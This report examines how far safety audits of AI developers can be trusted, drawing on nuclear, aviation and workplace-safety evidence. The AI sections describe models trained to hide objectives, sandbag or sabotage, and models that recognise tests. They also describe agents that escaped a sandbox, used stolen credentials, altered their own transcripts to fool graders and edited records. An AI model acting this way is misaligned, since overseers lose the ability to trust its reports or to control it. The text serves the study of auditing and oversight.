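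For each event, analysts start with a model of the plant built from event trees and fault trees. They mark the equipment that failed as failed, leave everything else at its normal failure rate, account for causes that could make several pieces of equipment fail together, and calculate the probability that the event would have gone on to damage the core. Suppose a storm cuts a plant's power supply while one of its two backup generators is under repair, and the other generator starts and prevents any damage. If that generator fails to start 2% of the time, and staff would then fail to restore power in time in 10% of cases, the chance of core damage was 0.2%, or two in 1,000. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

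The method also covers weaknesses that nothing has yet triggered. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The lining held and no accident began, but the NRC's analysts estimated that the cavity had raised the probability of core damage by about six in 1,000. The method therefore gives this event as much weight as 6,000 events at the one-in-a-million threshold, while a simple count of near misses would count it once.

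In 1977 a relief valve at the same plant stuck open and operators misread the state of the reactor, but the reactor was running at low power and they recovered. A very similar sequence at Three Mile Island in 1979 ended in a partial meltdown.

AI developers would need several things before they could copy the programme:

| What the nuclear programme relies on | What AI developers would need |
|---|---|
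| One clearly defined outcome, core damage | An equally clear loss, such as an agent that staff cannot stop within an hour |
| A legal duty to report certain events and faults | Reports of every escape from a sandbox, including harmless ones, to a body outside the company |
| A model of the possible accident sequences at each plant | A map of how an escape could lead to the loss, and which safeguards stand in the way |
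| Failure rates from records that many plants share | Pooled results from drills and planted actions |
| Years of reactor operation, to turn events into rates | Hours of agent work, divided by what the agents had permission to do |

The map is probably the hardest to supply. Analysts have a standard catalogue of the steps that human attackers take in cyberattacks. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* finds no such framework for loss of control, and concludes that tests of how likely models are to misbehave are too immature to supply the probabilities.

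Even a rough version could be useful. When agents gained administrator powers over OpenAI's shared service on 26 June 2026, an analyst could have treated isolation as failed and estimated how often the remaining safeguards (the alert, the staff's decision and the emergency stop) would also fail. Drills could have given an approximate figure for the stop. The chance that staff would let the test continue would have been largely a guess, perhaps 10% to 50%. Despite that wide range, the event would still have ranked far above a hundred escape attempts that the sandbox had blocked.

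A reactor changes little from one decade to the next, but AI developers would have to recalculate the risk from old precursors for each new model. An escape that took one model thousands of attempts could take its successor only a few, and the successor may find routes that no one has identified.

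## What if the model's reasoning is hidden, or the model recognises the audit?

A failure rate measured in tests is useful only if the model behaves the same way in ordinary use. An auditor can't check this by reading the model, because its behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, and nobody can point to the ones that make it flatter its users. By contrast, a programmer could have worked out what Knight Capital's dangerous old trading code would do by reading it, and the same is true of a faulty grader or a release procedure with a missing step.

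Good behaviour in one case is also weak evidence about similar cases. One model in AuditBench, a collection of models with planted faults, gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. An auditor who never posed as an Anthropic researcher could ask it to review the same essay 1,000 times and find nothing wrong. By contrast, an engineer who tests a valve at 50 and 60 degrees can usually assume that it works at 55.

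Researchers can see some of what happens inside a model by recording its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Tools such as sparse autoencoders break these down into features that often match recognisable topics. The features give an auditor clues about where to look, but they don't provide a specification of the model.

### Blind searches for a planted fault

Researchers test audits of models by planting a fault in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in its graders, and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams found it. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model. No team examined a harmless model, so the experiment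 did not measure how often they would raise false alarms.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added harmless models to the test and reported much worse results. Sandbagging means that a model conceals how capable it is, which could lead a developer to release it with too few safeguards. One team at the UK's AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests. The other three had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart by reading transcripts, prompting the models and examining their activations. It caught one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones, so it classified one model correctly, whereas flagging all five would have classified two correctly.

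The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in both sandbagging models, which helped the team find the one it had missed. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove sandbagging even if they can't tell whether it is there. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that the promising methods need deeper access than external evaluators usually get, so outside auditors often couldn't do this training themselves.

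Auditing worked better in a test where the models had not been trained to hide their sabotage from auditors. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless models. Petri, an automated auditing tool, produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher with two hours to review the results correctly identified all five models.

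Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but the evidence was obscured when it combined thousands of them. For example, if ten of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for bad behaviour and the rest score 2, the average is 2.04. An auditor who read the ten worst transcripts would see the problem. The harmless models in this experiment also behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Treutlein and colleagues believe Petri would have succeeded alone if the saboteurs had been compared with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5.

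### How reliable are automated auditors?

Petri uses three models. One invents a situation and plays the users and software in it, the model under test responds, and a third scores the result. Auditors can repeat this thousands of times, which would be impractical if people did the searching.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares auditing tools over repeated runs. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and was trained not to confess it. An automated investigator questions a model and submits ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which uses another model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%.

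Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Across the tools, the investigator succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that examine activations helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. The investigator also did not always use a useful tool when it had one. In two thirds of the runs that offered one particular prompting tool, the investigator never tried it.

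Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an earlier automated investigator that solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts, or 42% when researchers combined the findings of many runs. Combining runs is sensible because each one takes little human effort, but someone still has to decide which of the resulting suspicions are true.

| Experiment | Who searched | Planted faults found | False alarms |
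|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four human teams | Three teams found the objective | Not measured |
| Taylor and colleagues, before training access | One human team | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 harmless models |
| Treutlein and colleagues | One person with Petri | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 harmless models |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Petri alone | 1 of 3 | Not reported separately |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Automated investigator | 35.5% of runs, or 58.0% with the best tool | Not measured |

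The AuditBench percentages are easy to misread because an investigator succeeds if one of ten answers is right, even if the other nine are wrong. Every model in the benchmark also has a planted fault, whereas a real auditor with ten suspicions would have to investigate all of them without knowing whether any is correct.

An automated auditor's scores also depend on its instructions. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave Petri different background material and measured how often models appeared to cheat on coding tasks, on a scale from 1 to 10. For one pair of auditing and tested models, adding a real codebase for inspiration lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3. For another pair, adding transcripts from a related test raised it from 1.7 to 6.1. Much of the increase seemed to come from a short description of that test, because the description alone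 had a similar effect. Since scores can change this much when the tested model stays the same, a developer that reports a fall from 5 to 2 between two models should show that it used the same auditor, instructions and judges for both.

Automated auditors may also refuse to do the work. Some of Slater and colleagues' requests to GPT-5.6 Sol triggered a cybersecurity block, and they replaced their original judge, Claude Sonnet 5, because it refused so often. A developer that doesn't report how many tests never ran could easily mistake the gap for a clean result.

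### Are planted faults like natural ones?

Researchers usually plant a fault with a short, narrow round of extra training. This changes a small part of the model and can leave traces that make the fault easier to find than one that emerged gradually over a long training run. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compared the internals of models altered in this way with those of reference models. It ranked features by how strongly they responded to prompts that brought out the planted objective, such as promoting an invented dessert brand, compared with prompts that did not. In all six runs, the feature that matched the objective came first. But an auditor who didn't know the objective could not make this comparison between prompts. The reference models also did not share the objective, whereas a natural fault could be common to models from many companies.

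In other ways, planted faults can be harder to find than accidental ones. Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models came from people trying to defeat the auditors, while a fault that arises by accident may have nothing to conceal it. A naturally sandbagging model might also reveal its sandbagging by reasoning about it in writing. However, it might be harder to find if it adapted to the auditors' methods, which Taylor and colleagues' models could not do.

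Some models may barely show the faults planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unaltered model did. Seven passed. An auditor who reports no fault in one of the other six may be right.

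Some of these differences make planted faults easier to find than real ones, and others make them harder, so a detection rate from planted faults can't simply be adjusted up or down to estimate the rate for real ones. A developer that tests its auditors should plant several kinds of fault, some obvious and some well hidden, and publish the result for each kind, because an average would mostly reflect the mix it chose.

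### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that during a test of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would flatter users' political views, the model replied, "I think you're testing me", and asked the testers to be honest about it. That remark was harmless and useful to the testers, but a model that recognises a test without mentioning it is a bigger problem.

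Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks that it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured failure rate will be 0.2%, a fifth of the true rate. If it recognises all of them, even a million tests will produce no failures. The statistical limits on rare failures depend on tests resembling live use, and running more tests of the same kind does not correct the underestimate.

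An auditor should check separately whether a model can distinguish tests from real work when asked and whether it does so unprompted. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined both in simulated tasks at an AI company. A model that can tell the difference may not do so unprompted, but the auditor can no longer assume that it takes the test for real work. After reviewing Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the company's alignment assessment. METR also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more.

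A model may react to the person using it as well as to the task. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, published by Transluce in August 2026, gave models the names, e-mail addresses and occupations of 280 supposed users. A quarter were prominent people in AI, about a third of them safety researchers, and another quarter were invented people at the same organisations. With the prominent people, Claude became slightly less confident about its own behaviour and abilities:

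| Measure | Average change for prominent people in AI, compared with the general public |
|---|---|
| Confidence that it would act as it had said | Down 1.4 percentage points |
| Confidence that it could solve hard problems | Down 1.5 percentage points |
| Grade it gave to another answer, out of 10 | Down 0.11 points |

The invented employees produced smaller changes in the same direction. These averages are too small to undermine most audits, but some individuals had much larger effects. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the first measure fell by 5 points. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Zhong and colleagues then tried her name on 24 models from several companies, and 22 reported lower confidence than with ordinary users. The researchers chose her because her effect was among the largest, so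 the result is weak evidence about a typical employee.

The experiment gives auditors a practical reason for care, though nothing in it indicates that the models were trying to deceive anyone. Claude Code shows the model a logged-in user's e-mail address, so an embedded assessor who works from a company account may be testing how the model treats company staff. With very little extra work, the assessor could repeat a sample of tests under ordinary names and compare the results.

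### What written reasoning can support

A model's chain of thought can reveal a fault that its actions hide. In one of Treutlein and colleagues' tests, a supposed employee pressed a saboteur model to release another model without authorisation. The saboteur refused, so an auditor who scored only its actions would have recorded a pass. But in its reasoning, it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic, considered that the request might be a test, and noted that refusing could earn it more trust.

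Incriminating reasoning strongly justifies an investigation, but it isn't proof. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered activations to make models more honest, the models often admitted to faults they did not have. The auditor should look for actions by the model that fit a confession before accepting it.

A model's reasoning is much weaker evidence when it shows no sign of a problem. Zhong and colleagues found that newer models seldom mention the user's identity or the possibility of a test, even when the user's identity changes their answers. In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its reasoning, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. The change in Claude's confidence broadly persisted when the researchers turned off written reasoning, so that reasoning could not have been its only cause. They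 could read only summaries of Claude Sonnet's reasoning, a limit that many outside auditors share.

OpenAI found no clear evidence that accidental grading had made its models harder to monitor. But Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, warned that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. An auditor could test his warning by giving each new model the same tasks with a known temptation to cheat, then measuring the share of cheating attempts that someone could catch by reading only the model's reasoning. A fall in that share would be a warning sign even if the amount of cheating stayed the same.

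The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about what they were doing. In the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined, at least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their records, yet they seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but the agents may have learned from training that graders don't read their reasoning. If so, the reasoning was informative because the agents expected graders not to read it, and a later model might not share that expectation.

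### When the audit's own records are wrong

A transcript can be false even if nobody at the company has touched it. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face case, or about 7%, agents had made the recorded result of a command differ from what happened. All the alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious trials, but their automated search is known to have missed others, and more ambitious alterations would be harder to see. The agents' aim was mostly to fool the automated grader, and Wijk and colleagues found that they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. An auditor who relied on an altered transcript would still be misled, even if the alteration was meant for the grader.

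The analysis also had weaknesses. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (fragments of text) long, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. It wrote more than 1,000 pages of analysis, some of which was wrong. One copy of the model overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

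GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocent description. The copy that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy to review the summary, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but said they could not be confident they would have noticed.

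They had little choice, because people could not have done the work in the time available. The findings they checked by hand, such as quoted messages, deserve more confidence than estimates based on the model's classification of thousands of items.

### Partial remedies

Auditors can reduce these problems by combining sources that are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

| Remedy | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
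|---|---|---|
| Logs that nobody can alter | Later edits and deletions | Entries that were false when the log received them, and actions it never received |
| Analysis by an unrelated model | Blind spots or sympathies specific to one model | Errors that many models share |
| Records outside the model's reach | Transcripts that misreport an action | Actions that leave no outside trace, and the reasons for any action |
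| People reading a sample of the originals | Misleading summaries | Everything outside the sample |

A tamper-proof log would have preserved the false results in the Hugging Face transcripts. To catch them, the developer needs a second record, made by equipment that the agent can't control, such as a network monitor that logs every connection. The auditor can then look for connections that the transcript doesn't explain.

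Using an unrelated model as the analyst is a sensible precaution. Some evidence comes from an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues, summarised in MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026). They studied activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. They built the oracles from models with a planted fixation on either Italian food or military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation it shared with its target but caught the other one. The experiment was small and the tool unusual, but a model asked to judge copies of itself could have a similar blind spot.

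Unrelated models still make mistakes. Slater and colleagues used three judge models from different companies, which agreed only moderately on how badly a model had behaved. Before relying on any AI analyst, an auditor could hide 20 doctored transcripts among the real ones and count how many it reports. This would measure fairly well how often the analyst misses problems by accident, but an analyst that recognised the doctored transcripts might report problems honestly only in those.

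Wijk and colleagues checked the completeness of their evidence by taking 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looking in the transcripts for the actions that had produced them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but only a little over 90% of the activity itself, because parts of many transcripts were missing. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board's contents, agents had also gained enough control of the underlying system to edit or delete messages. The investigators thought this unlikely to have affected their evidence, but could not rule it out. Hugging Face's records, which OpenAI did not control, matched the transcripts in showing that the agents lost access on 13 July. Before an incident, an auditor has no victim's records to consult, and would have to arrange for an outside service,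 such as a cloud provider, to keep some.

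## Is there evidence that such audits prevent accidents?

An audit can prevent an accident only if the auditor finds a real weakness and somebody repairs it. If a second auditor would not have found the same weakness, the result depends on whom the developer hired. Researchers have studied detection, repair and agreement between auditors mostly in older industries, and usually one at a time. Even good evidence that auditors find weaknesses does not show that audits make accidents rarer.

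### Do the methods find real weaknesses?

Much of the research compares STPA with older methods. Leveson, who devised STPA, and her colleagues applied it to an aircraft's wheel brakes and reported that it found hazards that a standard aviation assessment had omitted, especially in software and human factors. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes that comparison and adds a more independent one from the University of Stuttgart. There, 21 students, randomly assigned to three groups of seven, applied STPA, fault trees and FMEA to the software of train doors, anti-lock brakes and a collision warning system for pilots. STPA produced more distinct safety requirements than either older method but took the students longer.

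In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied FMEA to a system that brakes a car if the driver ignores a collision warning, and compared the results with an earlier STPA of the same system. The results were similar.

Neither comparison shows that the extra findings were correct. A student who lists 30 requirements has not necessarily found more dangerous faults than one who lists 20. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and Hulme) addressed this by comparing the results of four methods, including STPA and FRAM, with a benchmark analysis of an imaginary job. STPA had the most hits and the second-fewest false alarms. But only one analyst used each method, so STPA's results could be due to the analyst's skill. The benchmark was also just another analysis, and any real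 hazard it missed would count as a false alarm if someone else found it.

### Would another auditor find the same weaknesses?

The largest study of agreement concerns HFACS, which sorts human and organisational causes into 19 categories. Ergai (2013), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, asked 125 people with similar training to classify 95 causes from real accident reports. She measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Researchers commonly want at least 0.8 and treat values from 0.67 to 0.8 as tentative.

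| What the coders had to choose | Alpha |
|---|---|
| One of the four levels | 0.79 |
| One of the 19 categories | 0.67 |
| The category "failure to correct a known problem" | 0.82 |
| The category "inadequate supervision" | 0.51 |
| The category "decision error" | 0.46 |

Coders agreed well on whether a manager had ignored a known problem, which is useful for an audit. They agreed much less on other failures of supervision. For one cause, 40% of coders chose a decision error by the person doing the work, while 22% chose a violation by a supervisor. If two auditors disagreed in this way, one would direct the developer to the worker for a remedy and the other to the supervisor.

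In their journal article on the experiment, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) concluded that HFACS was reliable but that training could improve. Two of the co-authors, Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, developed HFACS. With Cohen, they also wrote *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, which reviewed 14 earlier papers and found that most reported acceptable reliability.

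Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, disputed that count in a letter to the journal. He wrote that only six of the 14 papers had specifically examined agreement between coders, and that five of those six had found it unreliable. In three of them, overall agreement looked good largely because coders agreed on which codes obviously didn't apply. The US military's version has 149 detailed codes, and the Air Force stopped using it for its less serious ground accidents in October 2015 because it was unreliable. The reviewers replied that differences in method could explain why reliability varied between studies. I find Burnham's point about codes that obviously didn't apply persuasive, but his strongest examples concern the military version. Ergai's results suggest that the shorter standard version works tolerably well for broad levels but poorly for some categories.

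Systems-based methods have not solved the problem. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), 30 people who worked in safety or related fields analysed a fatal 2018 collision in Arizona between an Uber automated car and a pedestrian, then analysed it again four weeks later. Among ten of the analysts, the median correlation between one analyst's results and another's was 0.49 for CAST and 0.31 for AcciMap. A correlation of 1 means complete agreement, and the researchers considered 0.8 acceptable. The causal arrows in AcciMap were especially unreliable. When one analyst drew an arrow, another typically drew the same one about a quarter of the time, and analysts' second drawings often differed from their first.

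In both experiments the researchers supplied the contributing causes, so the participants only had to sort or connect them. An auditor has to find the causes first, so agreement could easily be worse. A similar test of STPA, which is used to identify hazards before an accident, also found only weak to moderate reliability. Salmon, in *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, lists a lack of reliability and validity evidence among the field's long-standing problems.

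Pooling several analysts' work may help. Dallat, Salmon and Goode, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, report that another forward-looking method reached high validity when they pooled participants' analyses. However, *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that pooling unreliable analyses collects false alarms as well as hits. This is a smaller problem for findings that someone can check. If one auditor of five suspects that a grader accepts empty programs, an engineer can test this by submitting an empty program, whereas a lone suspicion that managers are complacent can't be checked as quickly.

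### Do accidents become rarer?

The best evidence comes from government safety inspections, which are similar to audits but not the same. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) explains that comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones can be highly misleading. For example, because inspectors often go to dangerous workplaces, inspections could appear to cause injuries unless the workplaces are chosen at random.

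*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%.

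The same three researchers later studied a much larger federal programme, in which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a lottery to choose among 13,251 hazardous workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports that the chosen workplaces had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years. Only about 80% of them were inspected, and the estimated reduction for those was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). If the effect is real, OSHA spent around $4,250 for each injury avoided, based on a cost of about $3,400 per inspection.

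Inspections therefore probably prevent some ordinary injuries. But inspectors can penalize breaches of known rules, while an auditor looking for latent conditions often has no rule to enforce and no penalty to impose. Injuries are also common enough to count, and a company can reduce them without reducing its risk of a catastrophe. At BP's refinery in Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005, managers had taken a low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the whole plant was safe. According to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), management there did not welcome or listen to reports of safety problems. An auditor could have correctly reported a problem there without changing anything.

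Evidence for the audit frameworks themselves is weaker. Researchers tested a shortened Tripod questionnaire on 626 staff in 13 hospital departments to see whether its scores reflected differences between departments and not just between individuals. That check is necessary, but it doesn't show that departments with better scores harm fewer patients. There appears to be no published controlled trial showing that organisations have fewer accidents after using Tripod Delta, HFACS or STPA.

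### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, had not led anyone to remove the danger. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, explains why.

The dormant fault was a design that ran pipes carrying very hot air through a bay beside a fuel tank, where escaping fuel could reach them, with no fire detector or extinguisher in the bay. Engineers had created the danger in stages, by adding a second hot-air system around 1979 and in-flight refuelling equipment during the 1980s. The aircraft flew for years without escaped fuel reaching a hot pipe through a gap in the insulation.

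BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work on the safety case between 2001 and 2004. A project team at the Ministry of Defence managed the contract and completed the last phase, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found failures at each organisation:

- Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.
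- BAE left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and did not tell its customer the scale of the unfinished work.
- The project team gave the task to a relatively junior person without enough supervision, and accepted BAE's work without examining it properly.
- QinetiQ supported the work without reading BAE's reports or otherwise checking them.

In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, but the people responsible for the fleet did not treat this warning as a reason to question the safety case.

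Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He wrote with hindsight, but his conclusion doesn't depend entirely on it, because the list of hazards already included fire in that part of the aircraft. Someone who inspected the pipes in the bay because of that entry could have questioned the design without predicting the accident.

Nobody carried out a careful audit in this case, so it is poor evidence against careful audits. It is, however, strong evidence that a completed audit should not be treated as proof of safety. An auditor who receives a developer's safety case should begin with the unresolved items and ask the independent reviewer which underlying documents they read.

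### Could anyone have foreseen it?

Some critics think that even careful auditors will miss the accidents that matter most. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are inevitable in systems that have many parts that can interact in unexpected ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next before people can intervene. Adding a safeguard may make such a system less safe, because the safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest.

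Kroll and colleagues reply that people failed to act on hazards they knew about because of political, economic and organisational pressures. Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, argued in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that Perrow's explanation fits very few accidents. Perrow himself thought such accidents were uncommon. But investigators can nearly always find a warning after an accident. As with the alerts before the Hugging Face breach, they would also have to count the similar warnings that came to nothing.

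Even if Perrow is right, an auditor can help reduce tight coupling without predicting the accident. For example, the auditor can measure how long an agent can keep working after an alert and recommend that the agent pause automatically until someone responds. The pause gives people time to deal with failures nobody predicted.

A related criticism is that almost anything can count as a latent condition after an accident. If an audit lists "poor communication" and "time pressure", one of them will fit any later accident. Auditors can answer this by recording, before any incident, the exact weakness, the event that could trigger it and the harm that could follow. Independent judges could later compare each audit's list with an incident at the same developer and one at another developer, without knowing which is which. If the list fits both equally well, it was too vague to be a prediction.

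The safety researcher Andrew Rae and his colleagues raise a different objection, that safety work can make people more confident without giving them knowledge of whether the system is safe. They call this "probative blindness". The Nimrod safety case fits the description well. If a review would have approved the aircraft whether or not it was dangerous, the approval was no evidence that it was safe. Kroll and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI, counting audits that focus on models among "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals".

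This objection applies to an exercise that cannot produce an unfavorable result, and an auditor can check for that in advance. For example, before testing a monitor, the auditor and the developer could agree to stop the release if the catch rate is below 90%. If nobody can name a result that would change the decision, the test is probably not worth running as evidence of safety, although it may still train staff or satisfy a regulator.

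### What carries over to AI developers?

| Finding elsewhere | Does it apply to AI developers? |
|---|---|
| Analysts often classify the same facts differently | Probably, because people make the same kinds of judgement with even fewer agreed definitions |
| STPA found more requirements than FMEA in a student experiment | Uncertain, because the students had fixed design documents for well-understood systems |
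| Random inspections reduced ordinary injuries | Uncertain, because inspectors had known rules to enforce and counted common harms |
| Reviewers accepted a safety case for a dangerous aircraft | Yes, because overconfidence and unread reports need no particular technology |

The inspection results are especially hard to apply to AI because it develops so quickly. The federal study averaged injuries over four years. If a developer releases a major model every 110 days, the interval Gomez and colleagues cite, it would release about 13 in that time. Findings about who can stop a training run might remain useful throughout those four years, but a finding about a particular monitor might no longer apply once the next model is released.

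There are also too few developers for a similar trial. Suppose there are ten developers, each averaging one serious accident a year without audits, and audits cut that rate in half. If five were audited, that group would average 2.5 accidents a year in total, compared with 5 for the unaudited group. But chance would typically shift the difference between the groups by nearly three accidents in any one year. Researchers would need about nine years, or roughly 30 generations of models, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Catastrophes are much rarer, so a trial to detect an effect on them would take far too long to be feasible.

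No published study appears to have shown that audits reduce accidents at AI developers. Direct evidence from AI supports only the claim that auditors find real weaknesses. METR's attacks on Anthropic's internal systems exposed new vulnerabilities, and outside researchers found a gap in OpenAI's monitoring that the company said it then fixed. These findings are good reasons to allow audits, but nobody knows which weaknesses the auditors missed, or whether the developers' own engineers would soon have found the same ones.

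### Testing auditors with planted faults

Besides giving an estimate of an audit's detection rate, planted faults can suggest how many real ones remain hidden. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed this use for software in the early 1970s. If auditors find the same proportion of real faults as of planted ones, then

estimated real faults = real faults found × planted faults ÷ planted faults found.

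Suppose the auditors in the earlier example, who found 12 of 20 planted faults, also found 18 real ones. The estimated total is 18 × 20 ÷ 12, or 30 real faults, which leaves 12 hidden. If auditors are only half as likely to find a real fault as a planted one, the total would be 60, with 42 hidden. The experiments with planted objectives in models test only one part of an audit, so a full study would also need planted faults in records, procedures and responsibilities.

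One practical design would use a copy of a developer's training and release systems, with invented but realistic records:

1. The organisers plant 24 faults of different kinds, such as a grader that accepts empty programs, a test report for the wrong model and an exception that should have expired.
2. They seal the list and leave some areas free of planted faults, so that they can look for false alarms there.
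3. They assign 12 audit teams at random to three groups. One uses STPA, another uses questionnaires and interviews with actors playing staff, and the third consists of experienced engineers with no prescribed method. All get the same time and access.
4. Judges who don't know which team wrote a report record the planted faults it found, the false alarms and the ranking of its findings. They check any unplanned fault before calling it false.

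The study needs the group without a prescribed method. If its engineers find as many serious faults as the STPA teams in the same two weeks, the extra structure may not be worth the effort. The study would also measure how much teams using the same method agree, which the published comparisons of STPA and FMEA do not.

An artificial company can't reproduce a tired reviewer or a manager who discourages staff from reporting bad news. A developer could add a few harmless tests in its real organisation, such as a fake alert that needs a reply from two teams. It should not weaken a live safeguard for an experiment, and someone outside the audit should be ready to stop each test.

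A second study could then test whether audits improve safety. A developer with 40 engineering teams could audit 20 of them, chosen at random, in the first half of the year and the rest in the second. Until the second round began, researchers would compare how quickly each group repaired its known faults and how often its agents exceeded their permissions per 1,000 hours of work. They would have to count these violations with an unchanged automatic detector rather than rely on staff reports. Teams that share a service or talk to each other would make the comparison less reliable, and 40 teams are far too few to detect an effect of 3%. Researchers might detect a large effect, but only on near misses, and nobody yet knows how closely those track the risk of a catastrophe.
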